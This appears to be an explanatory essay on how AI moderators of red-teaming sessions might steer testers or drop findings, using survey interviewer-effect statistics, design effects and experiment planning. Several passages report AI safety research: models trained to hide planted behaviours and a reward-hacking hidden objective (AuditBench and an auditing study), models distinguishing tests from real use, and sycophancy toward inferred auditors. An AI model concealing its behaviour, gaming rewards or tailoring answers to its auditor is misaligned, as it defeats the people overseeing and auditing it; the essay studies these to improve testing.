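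Poor judgement matters less in red-teaming when leads are quick to test. A bad research proposal can waste months, but sending the chatbot the same question in dialect takes a minute. The moderator could pursue both the refund rule and the short reply without deciding which is more promising. The choice matters more for failures that appear only after a long conversation.

A model could also steer testers deliberately. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research in the four models it tested, but all four could distinguish the tests from real use when asked.

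### How the write-up can remove a finding

After the debrief, the moderator must still recognise the problem as a failure, rate it as serious enough to keep and include it in the summary. If each of these steps keeps 85 per cent of dialect findings, about 61 per cent of them reach the shop (0.85³). That is close to the r of 0.6 in the original example, even though none of the three steps would seem especially careless.

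Deciding whether an attack has succeeded can be hard. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many relied on the definition that came with an existing dataset, classifier or judging prompt.

The researchers then applied eight automated evaluators to the same model replies. One of the researchers read 1,040 of these replies and marked 48 as successful attacks. The table compares four of the evaluators with those labels:

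| Evaluator | Successes missed, of 48 | Share of successes kept | Other replies wrongly counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 85% | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 94% | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 56% | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 27% | 45 |

OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for misinformation. It also flagged some refusals because they mentioned bombs. If the shop's moderator used a tool like this to decide what to record, it could miss invented refund rules and report harmless replies that contain alarming words.

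The eight evaluators disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 replies, but these included 39 of the 48 successes. An overall agreement rate of almost 90 per cent would hide the disputes over most of the successful attacks. The choice of evaluator could also change which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier counted more successes against Llama 2 than against Llama 3 (4.4 and 1.9 per cent), whereas OpenAI Moderation counted fewer (3.5 and 7.7 per cent). The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

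Severity cutoffs can remove findings in a similar way. One evaluator scored 1,040 replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave about 48 successes (4.6 per cent), while counting only scores of 5 gave about 14 (1.3 per cent). A report that lists only "critical" findings could likewise omit the dialect problem, even if the moderator noticed it and rated it 3.

The attacks in this comparison came from software, not human testers, and one person did all the labelling. That person noted that they might accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible, and other people might have labelled some replies differently. The best evaluator, a GPT-4o prompt with stated criteria and a yes-or-no answer, agreed with the human labels fairly well, so using a language model does not necessarily lead to poor recording.

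Summaries can also hide failures because they combine similar remarks. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews with American homeowners about windows and doors. GPT-4o listed the customer needs in each interview, and a program grouped those with similar meanings under the most common wording. If the shop summarised its debriefs this way, one remark about dialect could be grouped with ten complaints about tone, and the summary would mention only tone.

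In the window study, the method seems to have combined too few similar needs, since four of the ten most common were versions of wanting low-cost replacements. Looser grouping would remove such duplicates, but a rare finding would be more likely to be merged into a common one and lost. A team that wants a short report should therefore group more loosely than one that wants to find unusual failures.

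### AI moderators can cover more of a planned list

The same market-research study provides the best evidence against the idea that AI moderators generally miss things. Deng and colleagues compared 139 interviews led by GPT-5.1 with 24 led by professional human moderators. Both followed the same guide. GPT-4o then checked which of the guide's themes each person had discussed and rated the depth of the discussion from 1 to 4:

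| Part of the interview | Themes on the list | Themes covered, AI | Themes covered, human | Depth, AI | Depth, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the products | 3 | 2.94 | 2.92 | 2.51 | 2.96 |
| Purchase journey | 9 | 7.29 | 6.08 | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| Brand awareness | 4 | 3.32 | 1.79 | 2.25 | 1.99 |
| Views of the brand | 6 | 5.88 | 5.12 | 2.71 | 2.38 |

The AI moderator covered more themes in three of the four parts, even though people spoke about 50 per cent more words to the human moderators overall. It also went deeper on views of the brand. The human moderators went deeper only in the first part, which had a limit of three turns. The limit doesn't seem to have held them back, since people spoke an average of 412 words to them in that part, compared with 100 to the AI.

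This is a strong result for a moderator whose job is to work through a list. If the shop's guide included dialect, an AI moderator might be more likely than a human to ask about it. The comparison has weaknesses, though. The human-led group was small, and the researchers recruited it separately instead of assigning people at random. A language model also did the scoring, so any bias toward AI-led conversations could have affected the result.

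A moderator can cover every subject on a list without discovering anything outside it. The researchers drew the themes from the objectives they had given the moderators, and unexpected subjects that participants raised earned no credit. Suppose the shop's guide lists refunds, deliveries and privacy. A moderator that discusses all three gets full marks, while one that skips deliveries to investigate a remark about dialect gets two out of three.

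The study's count of customer needs is more relevant to unplanned findings because it did not start from a fixed list. By that count, the AI had almost no advantage in equal samples of 24 interviews, uncovering an average of 111.5 different needs to the humans' 109. The AI found 238 in total, mostly because the same budget of about $5,000 paid for many more AI interviews than human ones. The result suggests that asking about every planned theme did not crowd out other subjects, though the count could also include needs the researchers had expected.

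In red-teaming, the people who write the list may already have a narrow idea of what can go wrong. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, argue that the field usually pictures a threat as a malicious person trying to break the system. This can push aside less dramatic harms, and one of their examples is language models marginalising dialects. The homeowners could at least bring up any need that mattered to them, but a tester told to think like an attacker may never try being an ordinary customer who writes in dialect. A moderator that follows the guide perfectly would have no reason to suggest it.

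## What changes when one model moderates every session

Human moderators have different habits. One might pass over a remark about dialect that another would ask about, so in a large team some of their influence averages out. If one AI model moderates every session, its habits affect all of them in much the same way. This makes the sessions easier to compare, but running more of them doesn't reduce the moderator's influence, and the size of that influence can't be judged from the results.

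### Why more sessions don't remove the error

Suppose each tester ends the session by rating how serious the chatbot's problems are. A simple model treats the rating as a sum of three parts:

rating = overall average + moderator's influence + everything else

The overall average is what the shop would get across all the moderators it could have used. A moderator's influence is the same in every session that moderator runs, but it varies between moderators with variance B. Everything else, such as the tester's experience and luck, varies between sessions with variance W. If K moderators share n sessions equally, the average rating contains K separate moderator influences and n separate sets of everything else. Its variance is therefore

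B/K + W/n

More sessions reduce only the second term.

If every session had a different moderator, K would equal n and the variance would be (B + W)/n. Dividing the first variance by the second gives the design effect, the factor by which shared moderators increase the variance. With m sessions per moderator (m = n/K), it is

design effect = (mB + W)/(B + W) = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is B/(B + W), the share of total variance that comes from differences between moderators. The classic source for this measure is Leslie Kish's 1962 paper on interviewers in attitude surveys. Scott and Davis (2001) derive the formula from the same kind of model in *Estimating Interviewer Effects for Binary Responses*.

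Now suppose the shop runs 200 sessions, the ratings have a total variance of 1, and ρ is 0.02, so B is 0.02 and W is 0.98. Twenty human moderators with ten sessions each give a design effect of 1.18. One AI moderator gives 4.98, which makes its 200 sessions about as informative as 40 sessions with 40 different moderators. The table shows the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average rating:

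| Number of sessions | 20 human moderators | One AI moderator | What the shop would calculate from the AI's sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.070 |
| 2,000 | 0.039 | 0.143 | 0.022 |
| No limit | 0.032 | 0.141 | 0 |

The values in the last column are too small because the usual calculation uses the spread of the ratings. A single moderator's influence moves every rating by the same amount, so it doesn't change the spread and can't be separated from the overall average. This makes B impossible to estimate from one moderator's sessions. If moderators' influences follow a bell curve, an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval from the 200 AI sessions would contain the overall average only about 62 per cent of the time.

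All this matters only if the shop wants to learn about the chatbot. If it only wanted to know what this moderator tends to report, B would be irrelevant.

The main risk for a team searching for failures is that every session may miss the same one. In the earlier example, each session had a 6 per cent chance of revealing the dialect problem, and 20 independent sessions had a 29 per cent chance of never revealing it. Suppose instead that a session's chance of revealing it is 12 per cent with half of all possible moderators and zero with the other half. With a different moderator in each session, the chance that all 20 miss the problem is still 29 per cent. With one moderator throughout, it rises to 54 per cent, and even 200 sessions would only reduce it to about 50 per cent. These invented numbers correspond to a ρ of about 0.06.

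### How large the differences between interviewers are

Nobody seems to have published a value of ρ for AI moderators, so the best guide is research on human interviewers. *Explaining Interviewer Effects* (West and Blom, 2017) reviews why interviewers differ at each stage of a survey, from recruiting people to processing their answers. Olson and colleagues report values of ρ from 0.001 to above 0.20, with medians typically below 0.02. *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey* (Beullens and Loosveldt, 2016) puts most published values between 0 and 0.05, but notes that some countries in that survey have much higher ones.

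West, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Interviewer Effects in Live Video and Prerecorded Video Interviewing*, list the average ρ from several earlier studies. The last two columns below apply some of those averages to the shop's example:

| Survey | Average ρ | Design effect, 200 sessions with one moderator | Lowest possible standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and social attitudes | 0.004 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
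| Various subjects, standardised interviewing | 0.018 | 4.6 | 0.13 |
| Job attitudes (Kish) | 0.02 | 5.0 | 0.14 |
| Various subjects, conversational interviewing | 0.030 | 7.0 | 0.17 |
| Fertility | 0.07 | 14.9 | 0.26 |

An AI moderator that writes its own follow-up questions is closer to a conversational interviewer, who can depart from the script to help people understand a question. Interviewer effects also depend on the question. Stefkovics and Ligeti, in *What types of survey questions are prone to interviewer effects?*, compared 31,270 values of ρ from 28 countries and found that attitude questions, other non-factual questions and questions late in the survey were especially susceptible to these effects. A severity rating at the end of a debrief asks for an attitude rather than a fact, and it comes late.

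Some of these values may overstate how much interviewers influence answers. Survey interviewers often recruit their own respondents, and *How Much of Interviewer Variance Is Really Nonresponse Error Variance?* raises the possibility that answers given to the same interviewer are similar partly because of who agreed to take part. A moderator that doesn't recruit testers would not have this problem.

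Consistency within one AI moderator reduces W, but B depends on how that moderator differs from others, so consistency doesn't necessarily make ρ smaller. In West and colleagues' experiment, for example, eight interviewers questioned 279 people by live video, and another 345 people answered the same questions from recordings of the same eight. The recorded interviewers were perfectly consistent, yet the average ρ was 0.012, almost the same as the 0.013 for live interviews. Both values are small, and with only eight interviewers the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two methods.

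Even a small ρ can have a large effect when each person handles many cases. Scott and Davis describe a New Zealand study in which 13 medical experts searched hospital records for injuries caused by medical care, a task similar to looking for failures in chat logs. The reviewers' share of the variance was only about 0.04, but their average caseload, weighted toward busier reviewers, was 687 records, so the design effect was 29. An analysis that allowed for differences between hospitals but ignored the reviewers would have given 6.4. The researchers had not assigned reviewers to hospitals at random, so the figure of 29 depends heavily on their statistical model.

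Such effects are easy to overlook. Scott and Davis found no published analysis of a large health survey that included them, and Beullens and Loosveldt found no discussion of them in 221 articles that used European Social Survey data. Having several interviewers doesn't guarantee a good estimate of B. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* reports unstable estimates from surveys that mostly had 30 to 40 interviewers.

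### Comparing two chatbots

A shop that only wants to know whether its new chatbot is better than its old one may not need the overall average. If the moderator adds the same amount, b, to the ratings of both chatbots, it disappears from the difference:

(old + b) − (new + b) = old − new

Using one moderator throughout can be an advantage when comparing an old chatbot with a new one. With 100 sessions per chatbot and the same variances as before, the standard error of the difference between the chatbots is 0.14. If one AI moderator handled the old chatbot and an unrelated one handled the new, the standard error would be 0.24, because the difference would include both moderators' influences.

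The argument fails if the moderator affects the two chatbots differently. Suppose testers expose an invented refund rule in 20 per cent of sessions with the old chatbot. The new chatbot never invents rules, but testers expose worse service to dialect speakers in 20 per cent of its sessions. If the moderator records 90 per cent of the invented rules and 60 per cent of the dialect failures, the shop will see failure rates of 18 and 12 per cent. The new chatbot will appear to fail a third less often, although testers exposed failures equally often in both. Running more sessions would make the shop more confident in this result without correcting it.

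Even an equal effect on both chatbots may not cancel completely, because a moderator that misses the same share of each chatbot's failures also shrinks the gap between their failure rates. If the true rates are 20 and 10 per cent and the moderator records 60 per cent of failures for each, the shop will measure 12 and 6 per cent. It will rank the chatbots correctly but put the gap at 6 percentage points instead of 10.

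Survey evidence suggests that interviewer effects cancel out better in some comparisons than in others. Davis and Scott (1995) found in *The effect of interviewer variance on domain comparisons* that interviewers in a large dental health survey added little uncertainty to comparisons between men and women. The interviewers' effect on comparisons between ethnic groups was two or three times as large.

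A fixed script doesn't ensure equal treatment, because the follow-up questions depend on the answers. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained programs to identify people with depression from semi-structured interviews, using either the participant's words or only the interviewer's. In a set of Italian interviews, one program scored 0.98 out of 1 using the interviewer's words and 0.79 using the participant's. Some programs seem to have relied on a few prompts, such as a question about whether the person still went to therapy. The interview then took a different course depending on the answer.

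On held-out English interviews, the interviewer's words were sometimes more useful and sometimes less. The experiment shows that one script can produce recognisably different interviews for two groups, though not that the interviewers changed anyone's answers, since the questions probably differed because the participants did. A moderator with a single guide might similarly ask three questions about the old chatbot's obvious failures and none about the new one's subtle failures.

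### When the answers depend on who is asking

The chatbot may also adjust its answers to who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested this with six language models in April 2026. Researchers who audit models for political bias usually give them a fixed questionnaire and treat the score as a property of the model. Törnberg and Schimmel kept the questions the same but sometimes added a sentence about the person asking, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

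They collected 30,990 responses to the Political Compass Test, to a political typology quiz from the Pew Research Center and to 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. For the survey questions, they checked whether each model's answer was closer to those of Democrats or of Republicans. When the asker gave no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 most partisan questions. This fell to 14 to 43 per cent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85 to 93 per cent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by the average change in distance from each party's answers.

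The models also reacted by different amounts, so the apparent difference between two of them depended on the asker. On the Political Compass Test, scored here from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-4o and GPT-5 looked almost identical until the asker became a conservative:

| Who seems to be asking | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated identity | −1.12 | −1.07 | 0.05 |
| A conservative Republican | −0.50 | +0.47 | 0.97 |

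An auditor who used only the standard prompt would conclude that the two models have the same politics, while one who used only the conservative introduction would place them on opposite sides of the centre. Both auditors would be consistent, but the asker's influence would not cancel out in either case.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the standard prompt already implies a particular kind of asker. When they asked models to describe that person, 94 per cent of 353 responses mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 highly partisan questions, the models predicted 75 per cent of the time that the asker wanted the answer Democrats favour. This rose to 87 per cent for a progressive asker and fell to 19 per cent for a conservative one. This could explain the lopsided shifts, because a progressive introduction adds little to what the standard prompt already implies.

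The models may instead have read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this can't explain why models expect a left-leaning answer when the prompt gives no identity, but they accept that it probably accounts for some of the shift. The same sentence shifted some models' answers much further than others', which matters more for comparing targets than the reason for the shift.

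The target chatbot normally doesn't see the moderator's messages, but a moderator that suggests wording to testers could still change who seems to be asking. If its suggestions make testers sound like auditors, and one chatbot becomes more careful with auditors than the other does, the comparison will favour that chatbot. The political results give only limited support for this worry. Introducing the asker as an academic auditor changed the share of Democratic-leaning answers by no more than five percentage points for any model, and a stated party allegiance is a much stronger cue than a slightly formal tone. The results also come from a program asking models opinion questions, with no human testers.

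### What counts as a new moderator

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an AI moderator won't ask exactly the same questions in every session. This variation belongs to W because it occurs between sessions with the same moderator, so 200 random runs still give K = 1. Törnberg and Schimmel's repeated runs suggest the variation can be small. In most cases, a model repeated its answer when given the same question and introduction again. Even with the conservative introduction, where answers varied most, the typical variation was about a fifth of the shift the introduction caused.

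Changing the moderator's prompt can have a larger effect, but it doesn't necessarily produce an independent moderator. The conservative introduction changed the models' answers greatly, but introducing the asker as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American" hardly changed them. A new prompt also leaves the model's training unchanged. Suppose half of B comes from the model and half from the prompt. If the shop uses one model with 20 different prompts, the variance of its average is 0.01 + 0.01/20 + 0.98/200. The standard error is then 0.124, which is lower than the 0.158 with one prompt but well above the 0.077 with 20 human moderators. The even split is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real split for AI moderators.

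A model update during the study could also create a new moderator, even if the product name and the prompt stay the same. Törnberg and Schimmel tested one version of each model and warn that other versions may behave differently, so we can't tell from their results how much an update matters. If the old and new versions were as different as two unrelated moderators, K would become 2. This would make the average slightly more precise but could make a comparison less precise. If the shop tested its old chatbot before the update and its new one afterwards, the standard error of the difference could rise from 0.14 to 0.24, as with two separate moderators. The increase would probably be smaller if the versions shared much of their training. If the update came halfway through the testing of both chatbots, each would have the same mix of moderators, and any influence that was equal for both would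 still cancel out.

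## Experiments that show whether a moderator steers

The shop can't measure an AI moderator's influence from that moderator's sessions alone, so it needs an experiment that compares moderators. Suppose it recruits several hundred testers and randomly assigns each to one of four groups. One group follows a written guide that asks everyone the same questions, and another has a human moderator. The other two groups have AI moderators that use the same prompt but run on models from different developers. All testers attack the same chatbot for the same length of time, and all moderation happens in text, because people give longer answers when they speak than when they type.

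Comparing an AI moderator with the written guide shows the effect of reading and responding to testers' answers. The shop can also compare the AI moderator with the human moderators to see what it would gain or lose by replacing them. If the two AI moderators differ by more than chance would explain, the models must be the cause, because they share a prompt. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, so the shop's results below are invented.

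### Random assignment

The logic comes from survey research. In 1946, the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis described "interpenetrating samples", in which the organisers split one random sample of people into several smaller random samples and give each to a different interviewer. Every interviewer then questions the same mix of people, apart from chance differences, so any difference in the answers too large to be chance comes from the interviewers. Without random assignment, an interviewer who works in a poor district may record more money troubles because people there have more of them. The shop would have the same problem if it let testers choose their moderator and people who like chatbots chose the AI moderators.

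Chance could still put most of the dialect speakers in one condition, and they are the testers most likely to find the dialect problem. The shop can prevent this by randomly dividing the dialect speakers evenly among the four conditions, then doing the same with everyone else.

The human condition needs several moderators, because a single one would show only that person's habits. Since sessions in this condition share moderators, the design effect applies again, and the condition also needs somewhat more sessions. The AI conditions contain only two moderators, however many sessions they run. If both neglect dialect, the shop has reason to worry about other AI moderators but can't say how common the problem is.

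*Separating interviewer and sampling point effects* (2005) describes a national survey with interpenetrating samples. It suggests that interviewers can more easily draw out different interpretations when a subject is unfamiliar or people have no settled view of it. A curt reply to a dialect speaker is more open to interpretation than an invented refund rule. The experiment should therefore include ambiguous failures as well as obvious ones, or it may miss the moderators' influence where it is greatest.

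### Planting known failures

Random assignment can show that moderators differ, but not what all of them miss. If testers find five failures in every condition, the chatbot may contain five failures or fifty. The shop can measure how often testers find a failure by planting known flaws, called seeded failures, in the chatbot. If it plants the dialect problem and testers report it in 40 of 100 sessions, the discovery rate for that problem is 40 per cent.

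Software testers use the same idea, which they call "error seeding". Suppose they plant 20 bugs in a program, and a review finds 15 of them along with 30 bugs that nobody planted. The review seems to catch three-quarters of bugs, so the program probably had about 40 natural ones (30 ÷ 0.75), of which ten remain hidden. This estimate assumes that natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones. Comparing moderators requires only the weaker assumption that a moderator affects the search for planted and natural failures in a similar way.

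The simplest way to plant a failure in a chatbot is to add a hidden instruction, such as "leave out the tracking link if the customer writes in dialect", but a tester might get the chatbot to reveal it. The alternative is to train the failure into the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 behaviours, including flattery and made-up citations, to create 56 altered versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained some versions on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many versions admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to.

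The closest precedent with human investigators is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking (earning high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to measure) and trained it to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams that didn't know the objective discovered it. Four teams are far too few to compare moderators, but the result shows that people can find planted behaviours in a language model. People who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise, so the shop would need new testers or new failures for each round.

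Before the experiment, someone who knows about the planted failures has to check that they occur. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models against criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and the researchers had to be fairly confident that it did so at least 20 percentage points more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. If the shop skipped this check, it might blame a moderator for missing a failure that the chatbot rarely produced. The shop should also confirm that the chatbot treats the same customers normally when they write in the standard language, or testers would find the "dialect" failure without using dialect.

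A planted flaw also has to resemble a real one. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that records what AI agents do. The developers planted a fake access key to see whether the software would remove it from the records, but the key didn't look real, so the scanner left it in place in all ten runs. An earlier draft had reported perfect detection, based on scenarios that never tested detection. When the developers planted 14 keys that looked more realistic, the software removed all of them in every run.

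Training a failure into a model can cause other damage. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two altered models that both showed a planted behaviour about 71 per cent of the time. One answered ordinary messages normally, while the other repeated itself. A tester who got the second model might spend the session on the repetition and never reach the planted failure. Wang and colleagues reduced such damage by training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of examples alone, and by blending the altered model with the original.

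*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this kind of training leaves another artefact, signs of its purpose in the model's internal signals. That could make a planted failure unrealistically easy to find with tools that read those signals, but it matters less for testers who see only a chat window.

The people who write the moderators' prompts shouldn't know what the shop has planted. In a software experiment with nine planted bugs, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that a complete bug-finding system found all nine, although the small language model in it could not trigger any of them by itself. The system's developers had repeatedly adjusted it using those same bugs, so the paper warns against treating the perfect score as a measure of general ability. Similarly, a moderator whose developer had added "ask about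 dialect" to its prompt would do well on the planted dialect problem because it had been told what to look for.

The shop should also count false reports, because a moderator that encourages testers to report everything will find more of the planted failures. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), AI agents looking for flaws in simulated laboratories claimed to have found 39, of which 13 were real, 11 were acceptable limits of the simulation and 15 were false alarms. Some sessions with an unaltered chatbot would show how often testers report the dialect problem when the shop hasn't planted it, and might reveal that the chatbot already had the problem.

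With seeding, the shop can plant only failures that somebody has thought of. A moderator could do well on all of them and still steer testers away from a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

### A poor moderator or a selective one

Suppose the shop plants three failures in the chatbot, and the discovery rates for three of the four conditions are as follows:

| Moderator | Invented refund rule | Data leak | Worse answers in dialect | Average |
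|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written guide | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| AI moderator A | 50% | 40% | 31% | 40% |
| AI moderator B | 75% | 50% | 20% | 48% |

AI moderator A does worse than the written guide on every problem. AI moderator B does almost as well as the guide on average, but its testers find the dialect problem only half as often as testers using the guide. The average therefore favours B over A, even though B is the one whose testers underexplore one problem in particular.

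To separate these patterns, the shop can record whether each session found each planted failure and fit a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

log odds of discovery = constant + moderator + failure type + (moderator × failure type)

The moderator term, or main effect, captures how much better or worse a moderator is overall. The failure-type term accounts for some failures being harder to find than others. The interaction term captures whether a moderator's advantage or disadvantage depends on the type of failure.

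With moderator A, the odds of finding each failure are about two-thirds of the odds with the written guide, so there is a main effect and practically no interaction. With B, the odds double for the refund rule, stay the same for the data leak and fall by more than 60 per cent for dialect. This large interaction is the sign of selective underexploration. The full analysis also needs a term for each tester, because results from one session are related, and a term for each human moderator.

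An interaction can appear on one scale but not on another. Suppose a moderator lowers one discovery rate from 50 to 40 per cent and another from 15 to 5 per cent. Both rates fall by ten percentage points, so there is no interaction on that scale. But the odds fall by a third in the first case and by 70 per cent in the second, so there is an interaction on the odds scale. Experimenters should choose the scale before they see the results.

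The *AuditBench* experiments contain a real example of an interaction, although the investigators were AI agents and not people. Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 question each altered model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. In some runs, it could also read summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, had already held with the model:

| Behaviour to find | Chat only | Chat and Petri summaries |
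|---|---|---|
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

The overall rates differ by less than five percentage points, even though there was a large gain on one behaviour and a large loss on another. Agents that read the summaries sent about a third as many test messages as the others, and half of these agents used their messages to check ideas from Petri. A moderator that offers testers ideas might similarly help them find some failures while distracting them from others. But the table shows two of the most striking of the 14 behaviours, so the typical interaction was probably smaller.

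The same analysis can show where the selectivity arises in the shop's experiment. The chat log shows whether a tester tried dialect and whether the chatbot then gave a worse answer, and the written record shows whether anyone reported it. If B's testers rarely try dialect, the moderator is influencing the search (t). If they try it and see the bad reply but don't report it, the problem is in the debrief or the write-up (r).

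The interaction compares moderators only with one another. If all four conditions lead testers away from dialect equally, the dialect problem will look hard to find. To check whether it is, the shop could tell a small extra group exactly what to try. If nearly everyone in that group finds the problem, it is easy to expose, and the four conditions must be failing to prompt testers to look for it or report it.

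### How many sessions the experiment needs

Suppose the shop wants to know whether two moderators differ on the dialect problem, and the true discovery rates are 60 and 40 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and it wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real one. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula:

sessions per condition = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

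The 0.5 is the average of the two rates. With four conditions, the shop would need about 390 sessions. Comparing every pair of conditions would mean six comparisons, each of which should use a stricter threshold. A simple correction raises the requirement to about 150 sessions per condition.

Detecting an interaction usually takes more sessions because it involves four uncertain rates instead of two. The last two rows of this table use a similar formula for the difference between two differences, and assume that finding one failure doesn't affect the chance of finding the other:

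| What the shop wants to detect | Sessions per condition |
|---|---|
| Dialect found in 60% or 40% of sessions | 97 |
| Dialect found in 55% or 45% | 392 |
| Dialect found in 12% or 6% | 356 |
| Dialect falls from 60% to 40%, refunds stay at 60% | 189 |
| Dialect falls from 60% to 40%, refunds rise from 40% to 60% | 48 |

The last row is an exception to the rule because a moderator that moves testers' effort from dialect to refunds changes both rates in opposite directions. The difference between the two changes is 40 percentage points, which is easier to detect than either change alone. The real requirement would be somewhat higher than 48, since a tester who spends the session on refunds has less time for dialect.

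The third row is less encouraging. In the earlier example, a session had a 6 per cent chance of reporting the dialect problem. The shop would need more than 700 sessions to detect that a different moderator doubled that chance, even if it compared only two conditions. It could reduce that number by making the planted failure easier to find, but it might then learn little about rare, subtle failures.

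Planting several failures in one chatbot provides more data from each session. But if there are too many, testers will come across one every few minutes and have little need to search, which would hide the moderator's influence on what they find.

### Separating better questions from more questions

An AI moderator may ask more questions than the written guide contains, as the AI did in the interviews with university students, and do better for that reason alone. The written guide therefore needs about as many follow-up questions as the AI asks, at the same points in the session.

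Su, Liu and Hu (2026) used a control of this kind in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten main questions and then three to five follow-ups based on each person's answers. The participants also chose what to do in 25 moral and social dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices from the interviews. For 26 participants, the researchers added four follow-ups that were the same for everyone, so that they could swap one kind of follow-up for the other in the transcript.

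GPT-5's accuracy was 0.402 with the adaptive follow-ups and 0.394 with the fixed ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was −0.028 to 0.042, so tailoring the questions had no clear benefit, and any benefit was probably not large. But this task can't show which kind of question is better, because the interviews as a whole didn't help with it. Across all 46 people, GPT-5 scored 0.400 with the full interview and 0.392 with no information about the person, while always guessing the most popular answer scored 0.407.

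Adding the adaptive follow-ups raised GPT-5's success rate at identifying people's self-reported personality types from 0.326 to 0.543. The baseline used only the ten main questions, so the improvement may have come from asking more questions of any kind.

The fixed follow-ups also came after the dilemmas, and their transcripts were shorter (a median of 368 tokens, or pieces of words, against 532). The shop could avoid both problems by placing the questions at the same point in each session and matching their length. It could also give some testers the questions that the AI moderator asked someone else. This would keep the subjects the moderator tends to raise and remove most of the tailoring, although a few questions would make no sense to the new tester.

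Su and colleagues' study also shows why graders shouldn't know which moderator was involved in a report. When an AI auditor knew the outcomes, it found useful evidence in the transcripts for 63 per cent of a sample of correct predictions, but for only 15 per cent of the wrong ones. In a separate audit without that knowledge, GPT-5 was almost equally accurate with relevant evidence (0.431) and without it (0.410). In the shop's experiment, graders must decide whether "a bit short with me" counts as finding the dialect problem. They might be more generous if they knew the report came from the moderator they expected to do best.

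### Deliberate cues in both directions

Moderators may also get different results because testers guess what each one wants to hear, as Orne's volunteers did with experimenters. Removing every such cue from a conversation is difficult, so de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, add obvious cues on purpose. They tell some participants that they expect them to do more of something than usual, and tell others that they expect less. If the deliberate cues are stronger than any accidental ones, and people don't respond by doing the opposite, the behaviour without any cues lies between the two results.

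The shop could have its moderators tell some testers that it expects them to test dialect more than usual and others that it expects them to test it less. These are the shares of testers who then try dialect:

| Moderator | Told to expect less | Told to expect more |
|---|---|---|
| Written guide | 50% | 60% |
| AI moderator B | 35% | 45% |

Without any cues, the gap between B and the guide could be as large as 25 percentage points (60 − 35) or as small as 5 (50 − 45). B is lower even at the smallest gap, so some of the difference must come from something other than testers' guesses about the shop's wishes, such as the subjects that B raises. The method suits attempts, such as trying dialect, better than discoveries, because testers can't simply decide to find a failure.

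De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 standard economics tasks, such as sharing or investing money, with about 19,000 online participants. With weak cues, which stated only what the researchers expected, results in the two directions differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. With strong cues, which began "You will do us a favor if", the average difference was 0.6 standard deviations, with a maximum of 1.06.

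Survey respondents seem to react even less. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis. They then compared the original treatment's effect between those who were told and those who weren't, the same kind of comparison as the shop's interaction test. Telling people the hypothesis did not make the results more likely to support it.

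They then offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the offer increased the treatment effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about 5 in another. The offer had no detectable effect in samples from a survey company, where people seemed less attentive to the instructions. Professional red-teamers read their instructions carefully and may hope for more work, so they could behave more like the Mechanical Turk workers who were offered money than like ordinary respondents.

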